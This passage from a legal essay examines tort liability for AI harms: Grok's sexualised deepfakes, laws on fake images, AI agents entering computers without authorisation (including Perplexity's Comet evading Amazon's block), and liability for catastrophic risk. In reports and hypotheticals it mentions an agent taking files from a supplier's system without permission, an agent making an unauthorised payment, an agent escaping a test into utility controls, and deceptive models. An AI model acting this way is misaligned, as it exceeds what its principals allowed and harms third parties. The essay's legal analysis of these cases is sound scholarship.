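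Individuals also sued. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, alleged in January that Grok kept producing sexualised pictures of her after she objected, including one based on a photograph taken when she was 14. A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI knowingly allows such images and uses them to train Grok (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

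On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, and related companies (Barmann, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, 2026). The states also object to Grok's "spicy mode", which they allege the companies built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon adds that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. These claims concern how a business treated its customers. A woman who has never used X and whose photo somebody else uploaded is not a customer, which is one reason to give her a claim of her own.

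### The company or the user?

xAI's answer is that responsibility lies with the person who typed the request. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who, it said, had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that it was the first such case and that xAI was meanwhile defending suits that argued the opposite. Both sides could be right. Tort law often holds two people liable for one injury, and the user's guilt doesn't settle whether the company did wrong too.

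AI image generators are usually compared to cameras or photo editors, whose makers nobody blames for a blackmailer's pictures. The comparison works fairly well for a program that someone runs on their own computer, but badly for Grok on X, because xAI's system generated the picture on its own machines and posted it from its own account beneath the victim's photograph. No one at the company saw the picture before it was posted, but, as with a chatbot's libel, that is a weak reason to say the company did not publish it.

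Fault is also easier to show here than in libel. A developer can't easily tell which of its chatbot's many statements about real people are false, since that depends on facts outside the system. But when a user asks to undress a stranger in a photo, the problem is clear before the system generates an image. The developer can refuse all such requests and lose little, mainly the business of adults who want such pictures of themselves and could be asked to prove who they are.

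The American bills would still leave gaps. Under the DEFIANCE Act the defendant must have "knowingly produced" the image, and it is unclear whether a company does that when its software responds automatically to a user. A judge might treat the company as reckless once it had learned what people were using the editor for. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Semblen. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also supports it, because it is aimed at the people who make and spread the images rather than at platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who objected to the 2024 version, feared that it would expose platforms to many lawsuits even if they tried in good faith to remove deepfakes. These two readings conflict, and the bill's wording doesn't make clear which is right for a company like xAI.

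Under the NO FAKES Act, as introduced, selling a product creates liability only if the product is designed or marketed to copy "a specifically identified individual" or has little other commercial use. This limit protects general-purpose tools, and it makes sense for a website that offers clones of a particular singer's voice. But an app that can make a nude image of anyone isn't designed around a particular person, so its seller could argue that the bill doesn't apply, even though the app is more dangerous than one that copies a single star.

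The main reason for caution is how large the awards could be. If one in a hundred of Grok's estimated three million images showed a real adult who had not consented, $150,000 for each would come to $4.5 billion. That sum is defensible if the company kept the feature running after it knew about such images. If an image got past a serious safeguard, an order to delete it and block further requests gives the victim most of what she needs without a finding of fault.

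### Making and sharing

Most of these laws cover sharing a sexual fake but not making one. A person who makes one and keeps it on his laptop commits no civil wrong under British Columbia's Act or the current federal statute. In England and Wales, however, it has been a criminal offence since February 2026 to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

The law can reasonably presume harm once a sexual fake is shared with people who know the victim, because almost anyone would be distressed and the lasting consequences are hard to trace. Witnesses told an Australian parliamentary committee that an image is very hard to remove completely once it has spread, and that by then the victim has already been harmed. A threat to share an image causes similar harm, because the victim has to live with the threat. New Brunswick lets victims sue over the threat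 as a separate wrong, without proving damage.

A picture that only its maker has seen is a much harder case. If the subject never finds out, she suffers no distress and her life doesn't change. Steel's example of the person in a coma suggests that she could still be wronged, since someone has used her body, or a convincing substitute for it, in a way she would have refused. But people also have sexual fantasies about others without asking, and some make drawings of them, yet few people think a fantasy should lead to a lawsuit.

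A realistic file differs from a fantasy in two ways. Its maker has turned a photograph of a real woman into something that other people would respond to as a nude picture of her, and the file can get out through a theft, a shared computer or a change of mind after an argument. The second difference seems more important, but it concerns risk, and risk alone would not normally support an award of damages. After *TransUnion*, a federal judge might treat an unseen picture like a libellous letter that was never sent, although some privacy torts, such as spying on someone in her bedroom, have never required publication.

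The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* compromises by treating someone who makes a fake in order to share it the same as someone who shares it. Someone who makes one without intending to share it is liable only if he also knew, or recklessly disregarded, that the subject was harmed or was "reasonably likely to be harmed" by it. A man who leaves a fake of his ex-wife where she will find it would therefore be liable. If he deleted it the same evening, he probably would not be, and she would have no way of finding out about it anyway.

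The bill's remedy fits less well than its liability rule. It sets damages at a flat $150,000, whereas American copyright law sets a range, so a 17-year-old who made one picture and showed it to nobody could face the same sum as an adult who sent one to the victim's whole office. The bill does say that the claimant "may" recover that sum, and the Illinois judges read the same word in their biometric statute as leaving the trial judge some discretion. When someone has only made an image, a better remedy would start with an order to delete the file and add money only if the maker had refused to delete it, used it to frighten the victim, or known that it would reach her.

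### When everybody knows it is fake

In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and users viewed one post about 47 million times before the site suspended the account. Probably few viewers thought she had posed for it. If the wrong were a kind of libel, their disbelief would weaken her claim, as the journalist's disbelief did in the Georgia case against OpenAI. Their disbelief would not matter under the DEFIANCE Act, which covers an image even if a label or its setting reveals that it is fake. Congress's findings in the bill include a statement that labels do not reduce the harm.

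That finding is an assertion by legislators, but it is plausible. Classmates who pass round a fake nude of a girl usually know it is fake, and she is humiliated anyway because they are all looking at it. The next person to share the image can also crop out the label.

The bill also limits liability to pictures that are "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views them as a whole. A realistic fake with a large caption reading "AI" therefore counts, while an obvious cartoon of the same scene does not. A critic might ask why realism should matter if belief is irrelevant, since a cartoon can humiliate a woman too. The best reply is that only the realistic picture will fool people after it loses its caption, and that people respond to it as a view of her body. The line is rough, but a law without it would cover caricature, which has long been used to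 mock the powerful. In AQ's case, where the law had no such condition, the activist was liable even though a reasonable viewer might well have noticed that the head and body did not belong together.

### Voices, faces and property

An imitation that isn't sexual is often closer to a commercial wrong. When Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford car commercial in the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A US appeals court held in 1988 that she could sue, and a jury awarded her $400,000. She complained that the company had taken for nothing what it would have had to buy from her. Two voice actors made a similar complaint against the company Lovo, accusing it of selling AI clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed many of their claims but let them proceed with claims under the state's law against using a person's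 voice commercially without consent.

Someone in Midler's position does not need a presumption of harm, since a court can estimate the fee she could have charged, which doesn't depend on whether she was upset. The NO FAKES Act closely follows this model. It creates "a property right" that its owner can license in writing for up to ten years at a time, and that the owner's heirs can keep for up to 70 years after the owner's death if they continue to use it publicly. A right against fake nudes doesn't work this way. A person can agree to pose, but the law is meant to let her refuse, and the price she might have accepted is irrelevant.

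The property model fits ordinary people badly. A retired teacher whose cloned voice asks her son for bail money has no licence fee to lose. Her son has lost money and can sue the fraudster, if anyone can find him. She may feel that the fraudster has used her, but the wrong to her depends heavily on what the voice said and to whom. A clone that has her confess to theft should be treated as libel, while one that sings "Happy Birthday" at a family party hardly calls for a court. A fixed sum is therefore harder to justify for every unauthorised imitation than for every shared sexual fake, because the argument for presuming harm depends on most victims suffering some, and many imitations of voices and faces are innocent.

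A rule could still cover the worst non-sexual cases without requiring proof of loss. If a realistic fake presents a private person as having said or done something she didn't, and its maker knows viewers will believe it, she loses control over what she appears to say or do. That justifies an immediate order to remove it. Damages could depend on knowledge or a refusal to remove it, as with a chatbot's false accusation.

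### Satire, news and art

A July 2025 episode of the cartoon *South Park* ended with a lifelike AI-assisted video of President Trump walking through a desert and stripping naked. It was political satire, and sexual humiliation was part of the joke. The programme would have two answers to a claim under the DEFIANCE Act. A reasonable viewer would not take the scene as a whole for real footage, since the president's genitals talk, and the bill keeps the existing federal statute's exception for matters of public concern.

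The NO FAKES Act would be stricter. It excludes news, documentary, criticism, satire and parody, but not when the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. Holland & Knight (2026) describes similar protections for speech in the version that left the committee. Nudity by itself may not meet the federal definition of explicit conduct, but satirists would still have legal reason to worry. The sponsors' reason for limiting the exclusions is easy to see, since any harasser can call his picture a joke. But a public-concern exception lets a judge treat a picture of a head of state differently from a harasser's picture of a classmate.

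News reporting is an easier case, because a reporter who needs to tell readers that a fake exists and who made it can describe it or show a blurred copy. In 2021 a California judge dismissed a claim by the former congresswoman Katie Hill against the *Daily Mail*, which had published intimate photos of her, because the photos bore on her fitness for office. That decision relied on the photos being real, since a fake is not evidence of anything its subject did.

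Removal systems are the more serious threat to satire and art. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told senators that the NO FAKES Act would push platforms to take down lawful material. A platform that left a disputed video up could risk as much as $750,000, while removing a parody would usually upset only the user who posted it. Holland & Knight explains that the sponsors have added a way for that user to file a counter-notice, after which the platform must restore the video if the complainant does not sue within 14 days. But a parody of a candidate removed ten days before an election would be restored only after the election. A judge could address this with a fast hearing, but the person who made the parody would have to find a lawyer first.

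## Should an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a computer be enough?

An AI agent that reads a woman's files without permission and changes nothing may cost her no money, and she may never find out. If the files were in her house, she could sue anyone who walked in uninvited to read them, even if he did no damage. But a computer is a movable object, and American law treats movable objects differently from land.

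### Land and goods

In American law, a farmer can sue a man merely for crossing her field, but usually not for leaning on her parked tractor. The relevant tort for the tractor is trespass to chattels, which covers interference with movable goods. According to the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, the owner must show that the defendant took the thing, made it worse or less valuable, deprived her of its use for a substantial time, or harmed a person or something else in which she had a legal interest. In one of the Institute's examples, a child climbs on a neighbour's large dog and pulls its ears, and the owner can't sue because the dog is unhurt. English law is less settled, and some textbook writers think an owner can sue for deliberate meddling with her goods without proving damage.

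The Institute treated goods differently from land because an owner can use reasonable force to protect her goods, even against harmless meddling, and so doesn't need a lawsuit. Another reason is that people routinely touch each other's belongings, as when someone moves a stranger's bag along a bench to sit down. A third is that neighbours who cross a field for many years can acquire a right of way, so a landowner needs some means of objecting early, whereas merely touching someone's goods creates no such right.

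Only some of this carries over to computers. Nobody gains a right to use a server by visiting it often, and its owner can usually block an unwelcome visitor. But blocking works badly against a visitor that returns under a different identity, and a laptop may hold more private material than its owner's house does.

### Auction robots and angry emails

In 1999 Bidder's Edge, a website for comparing online auctions, was using software robots to read eBay's listings about 100,000 times a day. eBay had refused permission and tried to block the robots, but Bidder's Edge kept sending them through other addresses. The robots made at most about 1.5 per cent of the requests eBay received.

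In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal judge in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending automated requests to eBay's site while the case continued. He reasoned that the company was using eBay's capacity, however little, and that if he allowed this, others would do the same until eBay's customers could not get through. Twenty companies as busy as Bidder's Edge would have sent requests equal to about 30 per cent of eBay's traffic. That risk is a sensible reason for an injunction, which concerns the future, but it would be a poor reason to make Bidder's Edge pay damages, because the other nineteen companies were hypothetical.

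Another judge of the same court soon read the decision to mean that any unauthorised use of a computer was enough. California's highest court rejected that reading in a case about emails. Kourosh Kenneth Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent six messages criticising the company's employment practices to as many as 35,000 of its staff over almost two years. He didn't break through any security barrier, and he removed people from his list if they asked. Intel told him to stop and tried to block him, but he got round the blocks by sending from different computers.

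A lower court upheld an order against Hamidi. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, protested in its *Amicus Curiae Letter to CA Supreme Court* that this "effectively eliminates" the requirement of harm to the property itself. The California Supreme Court reversed the order by four votes to three in *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi* (2003). Justice Werdegar, for the majority, held that Intel needed evidence of injury to its computers or its legal interest in them, and it had none. The emails had not slowed the system, unlike the floods of spam in earlier cases. Intel lost time because employees read and discussed what Hamidi wrote, but she thought that no more an injury to the computers than an upsetting letter is an injury to the letterbox.

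The majority also rejected the law professor Richard Epstein's argument that a server should be treated like land. They feared that people would then need permission for ordinary things such as emails and links, and thought the legislature should decide whether to change the rule.

According to Lexplug's case summary, *Intel Corporation v. Hamidi*, Justice Brown argued in dissent that Intel had spent millions on a system meant to make its staff productive, and that anything that undermined this purpose reduced the system's value to its owner. Justice Mosk, in a separate dissent that the chief justice joined, compared Hamidi to someone who enters a company's mailroom, takes over the mail cart and drops leaflets on 30,000 desks.

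Brown's argument covers too much, because any message an owner dislikes makes the system less valuable to her in this sense. Mosk's is better, since he relied on the difference between the public internet and a company's internal network. It still seems weak on these facts, because Intel let outsiders email its staff. Mosk's argument would fit an agent that opens a stranger's private files much better than it fits Hamidi's emails, because nobody invited outsiders into those files.

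### The $5,000 threshold

The main American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes some unauthorised access a crime and lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note, a claimant must usually prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and so obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Victims can sue over a few more serious results, such as physical injury, without proving that much loss.

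Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating and responding to the intrusion. In an earlier case, Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that had used its site after being told to stop. Facebook met the threshold with the hours its staff had spent investigating and blocking the company. At $100 an hour, 50 hours of work reaches the $5,000 threshold. An entry that did no damage can therefore support a claim if the owner has a security team to investigate it.

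A private person seldom has a loss of $5,000. Suppose a man sets an agent to search his former wife's online storage, and it reads her diary. She spends an afternoon changing her passwords, and her loss is far below $5,000. Another federal statute, the Stored Communications Act, covers break-ins to email accounts and sets a minimum payment of $1,000, but two federal appeals courts have held that only people with actual damages can collect it. American law thus gives her a weaker claim than a company that can count its costs, even though the intrusion on her was worse.

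Winnie Tsige, a bank employee in Ontario, looked at the banking records of her partner's former wife, Sandra Jones, at least 174 times over four years. Jones lost no money, but in 2012 the Ontario Court of Appeal allowed her to sue for an intentional or reckless intrusion into her private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. It awarded her C$10,000 and set an upper limit of C$20,000 for claimants without financial loss. The wrong was the intrusion itself, and it would have made no difference to Jones if Tsige had used an AI agent to look at the records.

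### Amazon's shop and Perplexity's assistant

The first important American case about AI agents and unauthorised access concerns a shopping assistant. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can find and buy things for the user. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

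Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. Amazon sued that November.

It is hard to find much harm in Amazon's account. Before suing, Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a purchase to an existing delivery, and that Perplexity put customers' data at risk. Amazon also said it had spent heavily on tracking and blocking the agent, and it persuaded the trial judge that it had passed the $5,000 threshold. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the customers' permission was not enough without Amazon's.

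The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that only a person can "access" a computer under the Act, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and Perplexity had not. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

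The decision depends heavily on how Perplexity built Comet. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a company whose own servers contact the website might get a different ruling. At the June hearing, Judge Tung had suggested an alternative view, that the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. It is odd for the outcome to depend so much on which machine sends the request, since the customer, the shop and the purchase are the same either way.

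The court expressly left tort claims undecided. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court let the ruling stand on 10 September after Amazon asked for a rehearing. Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. It now relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

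That weekend Amazon had also begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself, seemed to store customers' login details, and showed people products without regard to their shopping history. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the assistant could not see passwords. This is a clear example of an agent entering without the owner's permission and causing little measurable loss. Amazon's objections concern control over its shop and what might go wrong later.

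A tort that required only unauthorised entry would not obviously help Amazon against Perplexity. If the user is the one who enters, the defendant would be a customer who asked an assistant to buy something. Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, points out that the ruling leaves users exposed in this way, because the court said Amazon could still regulate them through its terms of service.

### When the agent chose the route

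Trespass is an intentional tort, but the defendant need not have intended to trespass. A walker who crosses a boundary by mistake is liable because he meant to walk where he did. The deployer of an AI agent may not have intended even the entry. Suppose a firm tells its agent to find an old contract, and the agent, unable to find it in the shared files, gets it from a supplier's system without permission. Nobody at the firm chose that step or knew of it.

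The agent's own "intent" doesn't solve the problem. An employer is often liable for what an employee deliberately does in the course of the job, but that rule attributes one person's wrong to another, and the agent, which the Ninth Circuit treated as a tool, is not a person. California's AB 316 bars defendants from relying on an AI system's autonomy alone as a defence, but the claimant must still prove whatever intent the tort requires.

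English judges have faced a similar problem with dogs. The League Against Cruel Sports bought land on Exmoor for deer sanctuaries, and a pack of staghounds repeatedly ran onto it. The master of the hunt had not chosen the route, since hounds follow the stag. In *League Against Cruel Sports v Scott* (1985), the judge held that he was liable if he meant the hounds to enter, or if they entered because he failed to control them properly. If he kept hunting near land that it was practically impossible to keep them off, a court could infer that he intended them to enter.

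The inference suits AI agents well. A deployer intends an entry if it tells the agent to enter, or knows that the task can't be done otherwise. If the supplier complains about the first entry and the deployer sends the agent out again unchanged, the deployer should also count as intending later entries. Knowing that one agent in several thousand will enter a computer without authorisation is not enough to show intent, for much the same reason that OpenAI's general warnings about errors did not make it reckless about the accusation against Mark Walters. That knowledge may show carelessness if easily imposed restrictions on the agent would have prevented the entry.

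The evidence may be better than it was on Exmoor. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the log of an agent's instructions and actions to find where it left the task its user had authorised. In one of his cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While the man slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The task covered access to the event but not the payment. A log could also show whether the firm's agent met a refusal before it entered the supplier's system, and whether anyone at the firm was told. A deployer should not benefit from failing to keep a log.

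That leaves entries that nobody intended and reasonable care would not have prevented. Under the old common law, a farmer was liable when his cattle wandered onto a neighbour's land, even if he was not at fault and they did no damage. Parliament replaced that rule in 1971, and a farmer in England is now liable without fault only for damage and certain expenses, including the cost of finding out whose animals they are. The same rule would be reasonable for a stray agent, because the computer's owner would recover what it spent on the investigation and nobody would pay for an accident that caused no loss.

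### Which entries should count

The argument for making unauthorised entry enough for liability is strongest when a login protects the computer. A login is as clear a boundary as a garden fence, and a court can tell whether an agent went past it without asking what harm followed. The harm is also hard to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A business whose price list leaked can't tell whether a rival has used it, and may spend more on investigating than the list was worth.

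The argument is weak for pages that anyone can read. Search engines copy public pages without asking each owner, and comparison sites such as Bidder's Edge help people find lower prices, which is one reason a dominant seller might want to block them. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would deter journalism and research. If entry without the owner's permission were actionable per se, a company could forbid reporters to collect its prices and then sue them without showing any damage.

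Terms of service make poor boundaries for the same reason. An owner can rewrite them overnight, and few people read them. They can still be enforced as contracts, though. In 2022 an appeals court held that LinkedIn could not use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to stop the company hiQ from copying public profiles. LinkedIn then won on its user agreement, and the case ended in a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

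Amazon's dispute falls between these cases, because the account is password-protected but the customer has the password. Amazon's interest in keeping her assistant out is commercial and it can count its costs, so there is little reason to excuse it from proving them. Amazon has a better complaint if a company disguises its agent. The law gives owners of goods no claim for harmless meddling because they can protect themselves, and a disguise defeats that protection. A court could order the company to make its agent identify itself. But Amazon would then block the agent, so the order would in effect decide whether a large shop may refuse customers who send an assistant, which is a competition question that trespass law is poorly suited to answer.

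The woman whose former husband's agent read her diary has a much simpler case. Nobody entitled to give the agent access did so, the files were private, and he sent it there on purpose. She should be able to get an order to delete any copies and a moderate sum, like the one Jones received in Ontario, without having to claim that an afternoon spent changing passwords cost her $5,000.

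## Should creating a danger be enough when no one is hurt?

Suppose a chatbot gives a man workable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the police arrest him before he buys the chemicals. Or suppose a developer publishes a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy) without checking whether the model would help someone attack a power grid, and nobody attempts such an attack. Or suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and gets into a water company's controls, where an engineer happens to notice it and shuts it out. The woman whose diary an AI agent read could at least point to a specific intrusion, but the people in these cases were only put in danger, and most of them will never know it.

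Courts have mostly faced this question in cases about asbestos and other poisons, because people often learn they were exposed decades before they know whether it will make them ill.

### Nought plus nought plus nought

The leading British case is *Rothwell*, which the House of Lords decided in October 2007. The claimants' employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos, and X-rays showed pleural plaques, patches of scarring on the lining of the lungs. Plaques cause no symptoms and do not become a disease, but they are a sign of asbestos in the lungs. Law Gazette's *Issue of principle* put the chance of mesothelioma, an incurable cancer, at 1 to 5 per cent, 100 to 500 times the usual risk.

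The claimants argued that the scarring, the risk and their anxiety together amounted to damage. All five judges disagreed. A note by the law firm Pinsent Masons, *Johnston v NEI International Combustion Limited (and conjoined cases)*, quotes Lord Scott's answer that "nought plus nought plus nought equals nought". One claimant who had become clinically depressed after hearing about his plaques also lost, because the judges did not think his employer should have foreseen that reaction.

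The ruling ended more than twenty years of payments to people with plaques, typically £15,000 to £20,000, according to Morgan, who called the decision an injustice and urged the government to reverse it. The Scottish Parliament did so in 2009, and insurers failed to overturn its statute in court. But the statute declares plaques an injury, so a Scottish worker who breathed the same dust and has clear X-rays still can't sue over the risk.

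In 2018, the UK Supreme Court was more generous to workers who had become sensitive to platinum salts. They had no symptoms either, but further contact could have set off an allergic reaction, so they could no longer do their old jobs. The court counted their sensitivity as an injury. So a bodily change can evidently be damage without symptoms, provided it limits what the person can do.

American courts are divided on whether people exposed to a danger can sue before they are hurt. Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter, was healthy when he sued the railway company that had carelessly exposed him to asbestos for three years. He sought compensation for his fear of cancer and the cost of regular check-ups, but the US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997 (Adar and Perry, 2022, *Negligence Without Harm*). State courts can make their own decisions on claims for check-ups, known as medical monitoring.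 Courts in California and New Jersey have allowed some of these claims, while Oregon's highest court rejected a smoker's. Bexis (2023), who surveyed the states for a blog on drug and device litigation, quotes an Alabama ruling that such claims would "stand Alabama tort law on its head".

The American Law Institute has drafted a rule that would let people with no present injury recover the cost of medical monitoring if someone's wrongful conduct exposed them to a significant risk of serious illness. Schwartz and Appel (2024), in *Tort Law's Present Injury Requirement*, object that the draft breaks with the tradition of treating injury as essential to tort liability. Geistfeld (2024), in *The Equity of Tort Claims for Medical Monitoring*, finds no principled reason to rank present harms above future ones. Geistfeld also reports that the states that allow these claims "have not opened the floodgates"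 to large numbers of lawsuits.

A claim for medical check-ups is easier to defend than a claim for danger alone, because someone has to pay for the check-ups. The water company could make a similar claim for the engineers it hired to search its systems after the AI agent got in, but no one has a comparable expense in the nerve-agent case.

American courts impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, but only when the activity causes harm. If a blast hurts nobody and breaks nothing, the neighbours have no claim.

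### Is a risk already a kind of damage?

Criminal law punishes attempted murder, but there is no tort of attempted negligence. Goldberg and Zipursky (2002) defend that difference in *Unrealized Torts*, arguing that negligence law imposes a duty to take care not to injure others rather than a duty to avoid creating risks. On their view, a worker whose lungs are still healthy after a dangerous exposure has not yet suffered the wrong that the law forbids. They would still allow some claims for medical monitoring, but the remedy would be a court order for the defendant to fund check-ups rather than lump-sum damages.

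Other writers treat the risk itself as damage. The award would equal the increase in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm, so adding a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million illness would lead to an award of $10,000. Many American courts already do something similar for patients. If a doctor's carelessness cuts a patient's chance of recovery from 40 to 20 per cent, these courts award her a fifth of what they would have awarded if the doctor had caused the whole loss.

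The theory works badly for people who have not fallen ill. Suppose 100 workers each run that 1 per cent risk and each collects $10,000. Ninety-nine stay healthy and keep the money, while the one who gets cancer has only $10,000 towards a $1 million loss. Christopher Schroeder, an American law professor, proposed that wrongdoers pay for the risks they create into a fund that compensates whoever is eventually hurt. That solves the problem, but Adar and Perry point out that it looks more like a system of fines than like tort law.

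Risks can also disappear. If a speeding car just misses a pedestrian, the theory implies that she suffered damage for about a second and then fully recovered. Adar and Perry think it "highly dubious" that a risk by itself can leave anyone worse off.

Adar and Perry propose dropping the requirement of harm from negligence. A careless driver breaches the duty of care to a pedestrian before hitting her, so if the breach wrongs her, it does so whether or not the car hits her. They conclude that the law contradicts itself when it treats the driving as a breach of duty to her but denies her any remedy because she was not hurt.

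Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the duty was only ever a duty not to injure her carelessly. They also argue that people need some room to act without being sued for every lapse. Adar and Perry answer that the standard of reasonable care already balances one person's freedom against another's safety, and nobody needs a freedom to be unreasonable. That would be a good answer if courts could identify carelessness perfectly, but in practice a driver would have to defend herself against people who merely thought she had been careless, without an accident to help show what had happened.

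The stronger argument for dropping the requirement to prove damage comes from extreme cases. If someone plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger and the gun doesn't fire, he has surely wronged her, though she wakes up unharmed and may never find out. But he deliberately exposed her to a one in six chance of death. An AI developer usually doesn't choose to endanger a particular person or put anyone at such high risk. Suppose a careless release creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people in a city of eight million. Each resident's chance of dying because of the release is 1 in 80 million. It is hard to say that the developer has seriously wronged any one of them, or that a court should hear their claims one by one. The total risk can still be large enough to be worth preventing, but that is an economic argument rather than one about individual rights.

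### A billion dollars against ten billion

A city can control dangerous driving by making drivers pay for the accidents they cause or by fining them for speeding even if they hit nothing. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when each method does better. When a company pays only for the harm it causes, courts can measure harm that has already happened, hear far fewer cases, and leave the choice of precautions to the company, which usually knows its own risks best. This method fails when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, even if it isn't poor.

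Suppose releasing a model without a certain safeguard creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss, which is $1 million. The safeguard costs $500,000 and would remove the risk, so it is worth having.

The developer has assets of $1 billion, so the disaster would bankrupt it but could not cost it more than that. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 billion, its expected payment is $100,000. The safeguard costs $500,000 and saves the developer $100,000, so the developer releases the model without it. Owners who are neither reckless nor ignorant could make this choice, because they do not bear the other $9 billion of the loss.

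A charge on the release itself corrects this. If the state charges $900,000 to any developer that releases such a model without the safeguard, the developer faces a total of $1 million, including its expected $100,000 in damages. It will spend $500,000 on the safeguard to avoid that. It would not spend $2 million on a more elaborate safeguard, and it shouldn't, because the safeguard would cost more than the harm it prevented. A firm worth $1 billion can easily pay the charge.

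In a 2002 decision about Firestone tyres, Judge Easterbrook objected that liability for risk would make a company pay twice, once for the danger and again for the accident. The objection is sound when the company can pay for its accidents, but the charge here covers only the part of the harm that the company would never pay for.

The weakness of the charge is that, to set it, a court must know the probability of a disaster that has never happened, the size of the loss, and how much of it the developer could pay. If the court puts the probability at 1 in 1,000, it will set the charge at $9 million, and developers will spend millions to avoid a $1 million risk or will not release the model at all. If it puts the probability at 1 in 100,000, it will set the charge at $90,000, and the developer will again go without the safeguard.

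A court or regulator needs to know less to order the safeguard. The safeguard is worth its price whenever the probability of harm is above 1 in 20,000, because at that probability the expected harm is $500,000. A court or regulator could be unsure whether the true figure was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 15,000 and still be right to insist on it. This supports safety rules as well as injunctions, which Adar and Perry want courts to grant against continuing carelessness. But an injunction has to come in time, because no court can recall the copies once a developer has published a model's weights.

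Compulsory insurance would have some of the same effect, because an insurer charges for a risk before anything goes wrong. But insurers would need the same missing probabilities. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that private insurance works best when victims and losses are easy to identify, and that catastrophes such as nuclear accidents often need the state as a last resort.

### Charging for the disaster after a smaller accident

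Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed a way for tort law to address these risks without allowing claims for danger alone. He focuses on what he calls uninsurable risk, the chance of harm so large that no defendant could pay for it, or so destructive that no court would be left to order payment. If an AI system causes a smaller injury that shows the same danger, he would make the developer pay punitive damages that reflect the disaster that could have happened.

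The careless release in the example leaves $900,000 of expected harm that the developer will never pay for. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident that costs one victim $1 million. If that accident happened, Weil's approach would add $90 million in punitive damages to the $1 million. At the time of release, a 1 in 100 chance of paying $90 million is an expected cost of $900,000 to the developer, exactly the missing amount. Because the accident is so much more likely than the disaster, the punitive damages can make up that amount and still be small enough for the developer to pay.

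American courts would be wary of this sum. Adar and Perry explain that the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages are more likely to be constitutional if they are less than ten times the compensation, though it also lets judges consider the potential harm. Here they would be 90 times the compensation. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of the disaster, so the proposal requires much of the same knowledge as a charge.

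This approach also applies only after somebody is hurt. That is reasonable if minor failures of AI usually come before serious ones, as they might with a model that often deceives its users in small matters. But a model might help someone make a nerve agent without any such warning. And a developer that expects to pay $90 million for a $1 million accident has a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim before anyone works out how serious a risk the accident revealed.

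### Negligence and its rivals

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability for the most dangerous AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers negligence to strict liability, product liability, and a rule making developers liable for their AI as employers are for their employees. All of these rules require an injury, so the choice between them matters here for its effect on developers before any disaster.

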